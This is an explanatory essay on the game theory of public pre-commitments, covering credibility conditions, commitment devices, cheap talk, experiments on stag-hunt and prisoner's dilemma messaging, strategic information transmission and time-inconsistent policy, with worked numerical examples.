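# Public pre-commitments and the incentives of those who make them

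## What makes an announcement credible

In a public pre-commitment, a person or institution openly states what it will do and wants other people to plan around that statement. For example, a central bank announces an inflation target, a government promises foreign investors that it will not seize their factories, or a manufacturer tells its customers that prices will stay the same until next January. Most of the theory about such statements comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics and economics that studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, but political scientists and philosophers have also contributed. The main question is when listeners have good reason to believe the statement.

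An *announcement* is a public statement of what the speaker, or *announcer*, will do. By itself, it doesn't change anyone's payoffs, meaning what they stand to gain or lose from each course of action. The *audience* decides whether to rely on it. If the announcer wants the audience to rely on it, the announcement is a *pledge*, even if nothing enforces it. A pledge is *credible* when the audience has good reason to expect the announcer to follow through.

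The *state* is the situation when the time comes to act, such as whether costs have risen or a rival has appeared. In each state the announcer faces a *temptation*, which is what it would gain by breaking the pledge before anyone punishes it. Temptation can be negative. For example, a shop that promises to open on Saturdays, its best day for sales, would lose money by staying closed. The *penalty* is whatever the announcer loses in money, reputation, office or future dealings because it broke the pledge.

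### Best responses and looking ahead

*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), a review of the economist Thomas Schelling's best-known book, illustrates the basic ideas with a small game. Two people each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50; if both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is friendly, that person gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. A player's *best response* is the choice that gets that player the most, given what the other player does. The best response to a friendly player is to be friendly (50 beats 40), and the best response to an aggressive player is to be aggressive (20 beats 0).

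A *Nash equilibrium* is a prediction of what every player will do in which each player's action is a best response to the others' actions. In this game, "both friendly" is one equilibrium and "both aggressive" is another. Myerson justifies the concept by arguing that if everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by acting differently, so the players could not all go on believing it. A pledge is a prediction that the announcer makes about itself, so we can check it the same way, by asking whether the announcer would still want to carry it out if everyone believed it.

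Nash equilibrium is too lenient a test of credibility when players move in turn, because it allows threats that a player would be worse off carrying out. In a game from lecture slides at the University of Toronto, a challenger decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent firm then decides whether to fight or acquiesce. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters and the incumbent fights, both get 0. If it enters and the incumbent acquiesces, the challenger gets more than 1 and the incumbent gets something between 0 and 2. If the incumbent announces that it will fight any entrant and the challenger stays out, they are in a Nash equilibrium. The challenger does best to avoid a fight, and the incumbent's plan does not lower its payoff because nobody enters. But if the challenger did enter, the incumbent would do better to acquiesce than to fight.

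The remedy is *backward induction*. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines this as finding each player's best choice at the last moves of the game, taking those choices as given, and working back to the start. The incumbent would acquiesce to an actual entrant, and the challenger enters because it foresees this. In 1965, Reinhard Selten built the same idea into a general definition, *subgame perfection*. It requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be played as a game of its own, including parts the players never expect to reach (Streb, 2018, *Credible signals*). The incumbent's threat does not meet this requirement.

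### The follow-through condition

A pledge has the same shape. The announcer speaks, the audience decides how far to rely on it, the state becomes known, and the announcer keeps the pledge or breaks it. Backward induction starts at the end. Breaking the pledge in a state *s* brings the announcer the temptation *t*(*s*) and costs it the penalty *P*, so it keeps the pledge in that state if

*t*(*s*) ≤ *P*.

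At exact equality, the announcer is indifferent between keeping and breaking the pledge, and the usual convention is to assume that it keeps its word. An audience that knows the numbers can make the same calculation, and it will rely on the pledge only for states where the inequality holds.

An announcement alone adds no penalty, so *P* is zero. The announcer then follows through only where the temptation is zero or negative, meaning it would have done the same thing without promising. *Time Consistency*, a Money and Banking primer for general readers, argues that in economic policy, too, a promise lacks credibility unless something penalizes the policymaker for breaking it after others have relied on it.

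People often remember public statements, so breaking one can damage the speaker's reputation. That damage is a penalty, but making the announcement does not establish how large it is. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) accepted that a loud declaration could bind a buyer by itself, but only if backing down would mean an intolerable loss of prestige or bargaining reputation, and the other side was certain to find out and understood all this beforehand.

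Suppose a supplier pledges to hold its price for a year. In nine years out of ten, holding the price earns it 10 more than raising it would, perhaps because a rise would drive customers to a competitor. In the tenth year conditions change, and raising the price would earn 40 more. The temptation to break the pledge is therefore −10 in the ordinary years and 40 in the tenth. Without a penalty, the supplier keeps the pledge in the nine years and breaks it in the tenth. It needs to face a penalty of at least 40 to keep the pledge in the tenth year too.

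Binding itself costs the supplier nothing in the ordinary years and 40 in the tenth, or 4 a year on average. More generally, in any state with a positive temptation, the announcer gives up the smaller of the temptation (if it keeps the pledge) and the penalty (if it breaks the pledge and pays).

| Penalty | Years in ten in which the supplier holds its price | Average yearly cost of the penalty to the supplier |
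|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 30 | 9 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 |

The second row is the one to notice. A penalty of 30 changes nothing about the supplier's conduct: it raises the price in the tenth year, pays, and is still 10 ahead. Unless the customers themselves collect the 30, they have no more reason for confidence than they had with a bare promise, and the supplier is 3 a year worse off for having tried. A penalty of 100, on the other hand, costs no more than one of 40, because the supplier never has to pay it. (This assumes that 40 really is the worst case. If a state with a temptation of 500 were possible, the larger penalty would fall due.)

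So the supplier should bind itself if the customers' extra reliance is worth more than 4 a year to it. Customers who know the odds can already count on a non-binding pledge in nine years out of ten, but some may want more certainty before they design their own products around the supplier's part. If their business is worth 6 a year, the supplier gains 2 by binding itself. If it is worth 3, the supplier does better not to bind itself, and its customers should rely on the pledge only in ordinary years.

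The penalty needed to deter a breach also depends on how likely someone is to notice it. Customers will almost certainly notice a price rise, but they might notice an unannounced cut in quality only half the time. If the supplier would gain 40 from either breach, the penalty for a discovered cut in quality would have to be 80. Schelling observed that people often get round this problem by basing the bargain on something they can see, even if it is not quite what they want. For example, someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the voter voted, and may have to pay according to whether the candidate won.

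### Why giving up freedom of action can pay

An extra option can't hurt a person who chooses alone and whose wishes don't change, because the person can ignore it. But it can hurt when other people act on what they expect that person to choose. In the Toronto game, the challenger enters because it expects the incumbent to acquiesce. If the incumbent could not acquiesce, the challenger would face a certain fight and stay out, and the incumbent would get 2, more than it gets when it has both options.

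Schelling's essay was the first full treatment of this idea. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will pay no more than $16,000. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, he meets the follow-through condition. Agreeing to a higher price could gain him at most $4,000 and would cost him $5,000. The buyer's claim is now true, and a seller who understands the bet can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

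Schelling listed the bet's weak points. The seller might find the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the seller does not know about the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller may also have made a similar bet at $19,000, in which case there is no sale.

The buyer uses his commitment to take a larger share from someone else, but a promise usually serves both sides, so the case for binding oneself is perhaps easier to accept here. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a company that could not be made to repay it. His other example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but both know that once free he would have every reason to talk. That later freedom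 hurts the prisoner now, because the two may search desperately for a way to make his promise binding and not find one.

At almost the same time, Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, reached a similar conclusion by studying one person with no opponent. This person plans how to spread consumption over the years and may later want to abandon the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists now call this problem time inconsistency. With pledges, it means that the plan that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out once others have acted on it. Strotz's planner can precommit, either by closing off later options or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Strotz thought people did this all the time and gave up money to do it. They put money into Christmas savings clubs that paid poor returns, and he took his own salary in twelve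 instalments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. He expected people to regret such arrangements later, at least temporarily, since otherwise the arrangements would have had no purpose. The supplier is in the same position in its tenth year, when it cannot have the 40.

Strotz argued that people don't bind themselves more often because they don't know what they will want or what chances will turn up. They will therefore pay to keep their options open, just as they will sometimes pay to close them. The supplier's 4 a year is a price of this kind. He also described a second strategy, consistent planning, in which people give up on the ideal plan and choose the best one they will actually follow. An announcer using this strategy would pledge only what it will still want to do, and accept that others will rely on the pledge less.

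A *commitment device* is an arrangement that changes the announcer's later payoffs, options or control so that the announcer keeps the pledge. Course slides from UC3M, a university in Madrid, group these devices in much the same way. A firm can take on a costly commitment, such as building more capacity than it needs. It can remove its own alternatives, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Or it can hand control to somebody else. Posting a bond is a costly commitment, and burning a bridge removes an alternative.

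Game theorists took some time to absorb this. Much of their work in the 1950s concerned what groups of players could achieve by cooperating, and Selten remarked in 1964 that this approach had assumed away problems of commitment. Myerson credits Schelling with linking Nash's equilibrium to Selten's stricter version of it.

### Choosing the rules

So far the announcer has looked for a way to bind itself within fixed rules. In mechanism design, a field that the economist Leonid Hurwicz began in 1960, designers instead start with the result they want and look for rules that would lead self-interested people to produce it. Hurwicz defined a *mechanism* as a game in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed beforehand, determines the outcome from those messages. In 1972 he added the concept of *incentive compatibility*. Rules are incentive compatible when following them is in each participant's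 own best interest. In the example above, a contract that makes the supplier refund its customers 40 for any price rise meets that standard, but a refund of 30 is too small.

The standard is harder to meet when people know things that others cannot check. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) uses the sale of a piano as an example. The seller and the buyer each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both wrote down what the piano was worth to them, they would trade whenever the buyer valued it more. But a seller who asks for slightly more than her true value loses only sales that would have brought her almost nothing, and gets a better price on all the others. The buyer bids below his true value for the same reason. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both sides use simple bidding strategies, even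 the best equilibrium produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25.

The buyer and seller could pledge to be honest, but the pledge would fail the follow-through condition. Each gains by misstating what the good is worth to them, and neither can detect the other doing it, so a breach can't be penalized. Better rules would not fully solve the problem either. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in situations like this one, no mechanism that leaves people free to stay away can secure every worthwhile trade. The proof covers all possible rules because of the revelation principle, under which any outcome that an equilibrium can achieve under some set of rules can also be achieved by a mechanism that asks people to report what they know and makes it in their interest to report truthfully.

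A mechanism designer assessing a doubtful pledge would ask what the announcer will gain by breaking it, who will be able to tell, and what will happen then. The announcer's sincerity would get little attention. The answers to these questions depend on whoever writes the rules, who also has interests. According to the Nobel account, people with the power to choose an institution will not necessarily pick an efficient one.

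## Announcements that enforce themselves

When an announcement carries no penalty, the announcer keeps it only if she would gain nothing by breaking it. People arrange much of their lives through announcements like this. For example, someone who says she will be at the north entrance at six usually turns up there without needing a contract.

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds no one and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages still affect payoffs through listeners' responses, and that economists who ask why anyone would tell the truth under these conditions are confused on this point. If a misled listener would do something that also hurts the speaker, even a ruthless speaker has a reason to be truthful.

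A statement about what the speaker will do is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to fulfil it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

### Choosing a restaurant

Susan and Roberto work in the same building and want to have dinner together, but are driving separately. The town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one, the Empire, at the railway station. Their payoffs depend on where each goes.

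| Susan goes to | Roberto goes to | Susan's payoff | Roberto's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a good restaurant | the same one | 3 | 3 |
| a good restaurant | a different good one | 0 | 0 |
| a good restaurant | the Empire | 0 | −2 |
| the Empire | a good restaurant | −2 | 0 |
| the Empire | the Empire | 1 | 1 |

Both would rather meet at the Empire than eat alone anywhere, but meeting at any of the other three would suit them better.

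Suppose Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects to find him there. Going there gets her 3, going to another good restaurant gets her 0, and going to the Empire gets her −2. Her temptation to break her word is therefore −3, which makes the statement self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because if she were going to Eatery 3, she would want Roberto there too, and by sending him to Eatery 2 she would lose the 3 she gets from his company. So Roberto can believe her without knowing anything about her honesty.

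Susan's temptation to break her announcement depends on what Roberto does, whereas the supplier's temptation in the earlier example depended on the state of the world. If she thought Roberto was going to Eatery 1 regardless, she would gain 3 by abandoning her announcement and joining him. Her announcement changes where she expects him to be, which is enough to make her keep it, even though the payoffs in the table stay the same.

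Still, nothing in the payoffs forces Roberto to listen. If he ignores everything Susan says, she may as well say anything, and if her words have no connection with her plans, he is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right for two people going to dinner, but it means that cheap talk depends on a habit of taking words at face value until there is a reason not to, and the payoff table doesn't include that habit.

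It also helps if only one person speaks. If Susan announces Eatery 2 at the same moment as Roberto announces Eatery 3, both statements pass both tests, but the two still don't know where to go. Two people with the same interests can resolve this by talking a little longer. It is harder when their preferences differ, as when one of a couple prefers the opera and the other a prize fight, but both would rather go together than apart. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment on a similar game in which players coordinated much better when only one of them sent messages than when both did so simultaneously.

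### Hunting stag

The two tests give different results in another of Farrell and Rabin's examples. Artemis and Calliope must each decide what to hunt in the morning. Each cell below lists Artemis's payoff first and Calliope's second.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis and Calliope can each hunt a stag or rabbits, but catching the stag takes both of them. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts the stag, she gets 0, while the other has the rabbits to herself and gets 8. "Both stag" and "both rabbits" are both Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer "both stag".

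Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she expects Calliope to hunt stag too, and she gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. The statement is self-committing, with a temptation of −1. But even if Artemis means to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. The statement is not self-signalling, because she would like Calliope to believe it whether or not it is true.

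Myerson's game of friendly and aggressive players has the same structure. An aggressive player does better against a friendly opponent, so would claim to be friendly anyway.

Robert Aumann built an argument on this feature in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Even before Artemis speaks, Calliope knows that Artemis wants her to hunt stag. Artemis will promise to hunt stag whether she plans to hunt stag or rabbits, so Calliope learns nothing from the promise. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do", even though it is an agreement to play an equilibrium.

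Calliope also needs to be quite sure of Artemis before she risks hunting stag. If *p* is the probability that Artemis hunts stag, then hunting stag gets Calliope 9*p* on average. Hunting rabbits gets her 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which is 7 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only if *p* is at least 7/8. If Calliope was 80 per cent sure before the conversation, she should hunt rabbits, and on Aumann's account she is still 80 per cent sure after it.

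Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her promise to hunt stag, she does better by keeping it. She breaks it only if she doubts that Calliope believes it, and she makes it anyway because she loses nothing by making it. Aumann's argument therefore works only if Artemis has decided to hunt rabbits before she speaks, or doubts that Calliope will believe her.

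Joseph Farrell had made a related point in 1988. He found Aumann's criticism compelling if a player chooses her move before her message, but thought matters were rather unclear if she chooses the message first.

Two later papers formalize the opposing intuitions and differ mainly in how much they assume the listener trusts the speaker at the start. Schlag and Vida (2015), in *Believing when Credible*, assume that the listener believes the speaker whenever the speaker's incentives allow it. Suppose Artemis speaks before she chooses. If Calliope believes "rabbits", both hunt rabbits, and if she believes "stag", both hunt stag. In either case Artemis wants to do as she said, so Calliope can believe whichever message she hears, and Artemis picks "stag". But if Artemis has already chosen in secret, she gains by claiming "stag" even if she chose rabbits, so messages about past choices convey nothing.

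In *Language and Coordination Games*, Lo (2007) assumes only that the speaker and listener share a language, so that a listener who responds to messages at all responds to their literal meaning. Lo then removes, round by round, every strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. In the couple's choice between the opera and a club, this leaves one outcome, in which the speaker names her own favourite and the listener goes along. She can count on this because someone who plans to go to the club can only lose by saying "opera", so the listener can trust the message and follow it.

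Lo then considers an investment game in which each player gets 2 if both invest and 0 if neither does, while someone who invests alone gets −1 and gives the other 1. The speaker wants the listener to invest whether or not she plans to invest herself, so she has no reason to say anything except "I'm going to invest". The listener therefore can't tell a speaker who plans to invest from one who doesn't. The elimination stops after one round, and every combination of actions remains possible, including both players investing. This supports Aumann's view that talk alone can't guarantee coordination here, but it doesn't show how often people will coordinate in practice.

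The same issue arises when two competing firms talk about prices. Farrell and Rabin imagine one telling the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine", meaning that each will hold back until the other cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, the arrangement is an equilibrium and the proposal is self-committing. But each firm would like its rival to cut output even if it didn't plan to cut its own, so by Aumann's reasoning the invitation should be harmless. Competition law treats such conversations as dangerous anyway, and Farrell and Rabin think that common sense and the experimental evidence generally support the law.

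### Promising high effort

A statement fails both tests in the *prisoner's dilemma*, which Farrell and Rabin present as a choice between high and low effort in a joint project. Susan's payoff comes first.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan and Roberto each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Whatever the other does, each gets 1 more by slacking (8 instead of 7, or 6 instead of 5). So both slack and get 6, although both would prefer 7.

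Suppose Susan says, "I will put in high effort, and I expect you to do the same." If Roberto believed her and worked hard, she would gain 1 by slacking, so the statement is not self-committing. She wants him to work hard whatever she intends to do, so it is not self-signalling either. Even if Roberto were certain she meant it, his best response would be low effort. Susan gains 1 by slacking whether or not Roberto works hard, and nothing she says changes that. Only a penalty of at least 1 for slacking would make her keep the promise, and Roberto would need one as well.

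In a stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag would be worth keeping if the listener believed it, but the listener has trouble knowing whether the speaker expects to be believed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speaker's incentive is the same whether or not the listener believes the promise.

### What people do with such messages

Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in Barcelona with 252 people, mostly students, in sessions of ten rounds (*Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000). The organisers formed new anonymous pairs at random for each round and drew lots for who would send the message. The sender marked A or B on a slip with the words "I intend to play" and handed it in. The receiver saw the slip, and then both players chose. B was the equivalent of hunting stag and A of hunting rabbits.

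One version used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, in pesetas, so two players who both hunted stag got 90 each and a lone stag hunter got nothing. In two milder versions, the lone stag hunter got 10 or 50. The stakes were small, since 90 pesetas was about 60 American cents, but players earned around $10 over a whole session.

In 330 pairings, senders promised to hunt stag 315 times. They kept 296 of those promises (94 per cent), and receivers hunted stag after 297 of them (also 94 per cent). Both players hunted stag in 86 per cent of all pairings, compared with 16 per cent among players who could not send messages. Making the stag riskier hardly changed behaviour in the groups with messages. Players in those groups chose stag 90, 92 and 91 per cent of the time in the three versions.

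To test whether people felt bound merely by having marked a piece of paper, Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same written slips. Two cooperators got 90 each, two defectors got 70 each, and someone who defected on a cooperator got 120 and left the other with 10. Senders promised cooperation in 71 of 90 pairings and kept the promise in 7 of the 71. Receivers cooperated after 6 of these promises. Across all pairings, 90 per cent of actions were defections. The same procedure produced nearly universal promise-keeping in the other game, a gap so wide that the control's small sample of 18 people is not much of a worry.

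Charness also tested Farrell's remark about timing, using a version of the stag hunt in which senders had to write down their move before they marked the message slip, and receivers knew this. Of the 95 senders who had chosen rabbits, 63 claimed to have chosen stag, which is roughly the behaviour Aumann assumed. Claims of stag were true only 57 per cent of the time, and with these payoffs a receiver needed to be about 86 per cent sure that the sender had chosen stag for stag to be the better choice.

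The averages don't show how much the groups differed. Charness divided the players into six groups of six and paired them only within their own group. Two groups hunted stag almost throughout, two soon settled on rabbits, and two were still mixed at the end. The most cautious statistical test found no significant difference from the results without messages, although less cautious tests found some benefit.

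| Charness's treatments | Messages promising stag or cooperation | Senders who kept the promise | Receivers who acted on it | Pairings in which both chose stag or cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before move | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, move before message | 82% | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before move | 79% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

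Charness remarked that theory offered no obvious reason why the order of the announcement and the move should matter. Schlag and Vida's later model provides one. A sender who has yet to move can still respond to the receiver's trust, but after moving can only exploit it.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports a much less encouraging result from an experiment in Manchester. In it, 160 people played ten rounds, facing a different opponent each time. In the sessions with messages, both players typed an intention at the same time, saw each other's, and then chose an action. Some people played a game with Aumann's structure. Others played a comparison game in which the safe action always paid 800, so a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading their opponent.

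Players promised the risky, efficient action about equally often in both games, but they treated the promises very differently. In the comparison game, 137 of the 148 pairs that agreed on the efficient outcome reached it (93 per cent). In Aumann's game, only 32 of 130 did (25 per cent). Even there, messages raised the share of efficient outcomes from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent of all pairings, but promises to hunt stag were far less effective in Manchester than in Barcelona.

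The difference in payoffs does not explain this, because when Charness repeated his own procedure with the Manchester payoffs, 84 per cent of pairs reached the efficient outcome. He did not claim to know the reason, but suggested that simultaneous messages might be harder to interpret than one-sided ones, that people might take a written slip more seriously than a line on a screen, or that the two groups of students might have expected different things of each other.

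Two-way messages aren't a handicap in every game. They worked well in Manchester's comparison game. In an earlier American experiment on that game, which Charness reviews, the efficient outcome occurred in 90 per cent of late rounds with two-way messages, 53 per cent with one-way messages and none without messages.

Different expectations would be enough to sustain both results. In Barcelona, a receiver who heard "stag" faced a partner who would hunt stag 94 per cent of the time. Even in the riskiest version, she needed only an 87.5 per cent chance of this for hunting stag to be more profitable, so she did better to trust the message. In Manchester's version of Aumann's game, a player whose partner had also promised the risky action could expect him to take it about half the time. The threshold was the same, so she did better to play safe. Clark and colleagues calculated that the most profitable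 policy in their sessions was to promise the efficient action and then not take it. Later stag-hunt experiments have again found that messages make the efficient outcome more common, so Aumann's claim seems too strong as a prediction. But a self-committing promise that isn't self-signalling remains fragile.

Passing both tests doesn't guarantee the best outcome either. Clark and colleagues ran two more sessions, one of them with messages, on a game in which players who meant to play safe also wanted their opponents to play safe. People mostly kept their agreements, including 21 of the 22 agreements to play safe. But about half of the announcements were for the safe action, and players who agreed on it settled on an equilibrium that paid 900 instead of the efficient outcome's 1,000.

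Self-interest does not explain everything that happens in such experiments. Farrell and Rabin mention bargaining sessions in which people who could talk completed more worthwhile trades than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows for self-interested traders. They concluded that some people tell the truth despite an incentive to lie. Payoff tables cannot explain why people do this.

### When interests are partly aligned

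Besides announcing what they will do, people announce facts that they know and their listeners don't. For these announcements, theorists can say more exactly how credible an announcement remains when the speaker's interests differ slightly from the listeners'.

In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally knows her own ability and is applying to a firm called Rayco. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people prefer the easy one, Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, Rayco learns nothing from her claim to be able, since she would make it either way.

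In between, Sally might want Rayco to think her somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she lands in a job she can't do. Precise claims fail here too, because if Rayco discounts what she says by some amount, she can add that amount to her claim, Rayco can discount it further, and so on. Vague claims can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

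In the simplest version of their model, Sally's ability *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Rayco chooses a level for her job, and wants it to equal *t*. Sally wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is her *bias*, a positive number that both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and the one it wanted.

When Sally names an interval, Rayco's best choice is the midpoint, because her ability is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. For Sally to report truthfully, she must be indifferent between two neighbouring messages when her ability is exactly at the cut-off between them. Her preferred level there, the cut-off plus *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Call the cut-off *a*, the length of the interval below it *L* and the length of the one above it *M*. The midpoints are *a* − *L*/2 and *a* + *M*/2, and the point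 halfway between them is *a* + (*M* − *L*)/4. Setting this equal to *a* + *b* gives

*M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* intervals, of which the lowest has length *x*, the lengths add up to *Nx* + 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)), and they have to fill the range from 0 to 1:

*Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *x* has to be positive, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be below 1. The largest whole number *N* that satisfies this is the largest number of distinct messages Sally can credibly use.

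When *b* = 0.05, the expression equals 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so three is the limit. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and the next two have lengths 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467. Rayco responds to the three messages with job levels of 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733.

Suppose Sally's ability is 0.10 and she wants a level of 0.15. The honest message gets her 0.067, which is 0.083 too low. The next message up gets her 0.3, which is 0.15 too high. She would like to exaggerate slightly, but no slight exaggeration is available, so she tells the truth.

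| Sally's bias *b* | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Rayco's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.031 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.078 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The intervals are narrow for low ability and wide for high ability. Sally wants Rayco to think well of her, so an admission of low ability is believable and can be fairly precise, while a claim of high ability has to stay vague.

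At *b* = 0.25, even two messages are too many, because 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* equals exactly 1 when *N* is 2 and the lower interval has no length. One message then covers every case, and Rayco's error is the same as if Sally had said nothing. Their interests still overlap, since neither wants a person of very low ability in the most demanding job, but they can no longer use cheap talk to act on that overlap. At *b* = 0.24, two messages are still possible, but one of them covers 98 per cent of cases. These are the maximum numbers of messages. Where several are possible, there are also equilibria with fewer, and babbling is an equilibrium whatever the bias.

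The model deals with private information, and its numbers don't apply to promised actions. Sally's ability is already fixed when she speaks, so no later choice of hers can make her statement true, and the concept of self-commitment doesn't apply to it. It does apply to a promise to hunt stag, which the speaker can still make true.

Many pledges contain both kinds of statement. The supplier that promised to hold its price for a year may know better than its customers how often costs jump. The follow-through condition applies to its promise, which is about what it will do. Its estimate of the risk is about what it knows. Customers can still learn roughly how large the risk is from that estimate if the supplier wants them to underestimate it only slightly. But if the supplier wants them to think the risk is negligible whatever the truth, they should ignore the estimate and look for evidence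 elsewhere.

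## How interests come apart after the announcement

In ordinary years the supplier is happy to hold its price, because a rise would send its customers to a competitor. But if customers believe its pledge and redesign their products around its part, they can no longer switch quickly, so the supplier can raise the price and keep their business. The supplier may have been sincere when it made the pledge in January, but it loses its reason to keep the pledge once customers have relied on it.

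The incentive to keep a sincere pledge can also disappear even if the audience does nothing. An outside event can change the payoffs, as when the price of copper doubles and the supplier starts to lose money on every part. Or the decision-maker can change. The owner may come to care more about quick profits than about steady customers, or may sell the firm to someone who already does.

The audience can foresee some of these changes better than others. Customers who know the trade can work out beforehand what the supplier will gain once they depend on it, so they avoid depending on it and the pledge fails as soon as the supplier makes it. Copper prices are harder to predict. Customers may know that prices jump about once in ten years, and rely on the pledge a little less, but they can't know which year it will happen. Changes in the decision-maker vary in how predictable they are. The audience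 knows when an election will be held and often knows what the challenger wants, but even the decision-maker may not foresee a change in their own views.

If customers don't expect the supplier to raise its price, they rely fully on its pledge, and the pledge works until the price rises. The customers then lose, because they have paid for a redesign and must also pay the higher price. If they do expect the increase, the supplier loses, because it never gets the extra business it hoped to win.

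### Policies that are best until people act on them

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, studied the case in which people's reliance on an announced policy creates the temptation to abandon it. They imagined a government that wants only what society wants and knows exactly what its policies will do. They concluded that even this government should not choose the best policy afresh at each date, as an engineer steers a machine, because people, unlike machines, act on what they expect the government to do later. They had set out to show that the engineer's methods would work in such an economy. They noticed the difficulty early but thought it minor, and changed their minds partly because of criticism from the economist Christopher Sims.

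Their proof needs only two periods. The public makes a decision *x*₁ in the first and *x*₂ in the second, and the government chooses policies *g*₁ and *g*₂. Social welfare *S* depends on all four. When the second period arrives, *x*₁ is in the past, so the government chooses *g*₂ to satisfy

∂*S*/∂*g*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*g*₂) = 0.

This covers the direct effect of the policy and its effect through what people do next. But people chose *x*₁ with an eye to *g*₂. A government that could settle *g*₂ in advance would therefore add a further term to the left-hand side:

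(∂*x*₁/∂*g*₂) [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

The two policies coincide only if this term is zero, meaning that either people ignored future policy when they chose *x*₁ or their choice did not affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if it is best at each date, given what people have already done and that the government will choose its later policies in the same way. Backward induction leads to this policy, which in general is not the best one. The government still takes the whole future into account, but it leaves out the effect of its policy on decisions that people have already made.

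Patents are a familiar example. Once an inventor has developed a product, society does best to let everyone copy it. But if inventors expected that, few would spend money on research. Kydland and Prescott point out that hardly anyone proposes deciding after each invention whether to allow copying. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, and compare the effects of different rules.

Savings work in the same way. *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (Chari, 1988) presents a model, adapted from earlier work, in which people first eat or store what they have and later work for wages. The government must then raise a fixed sum by taxing stored goods and wages. Suppose each person starts with 100 units, anything stored grows by a quarter, and the government needs 150 per person. It wants to keep the tax on wages low because that tax discourages work.

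If the government could bind itself, it would take 20 per cent of stored goods. A person who stored 100 would have 125, pay 25 and keep 100, which is no worse than eating the 100 at the start. (Chari assumes that people save when they are indifferent.) The other 125 would come from wages. But once the goods are in store, taxing them can't discourage anybody from storing them, so the government does better to take all 125 and raise only 25 from wages. People foresee this and store nothing, so the whole 150 has to come from wages. Everybody is worse off because the government couldn't bind itself, even though it never broke a promise.

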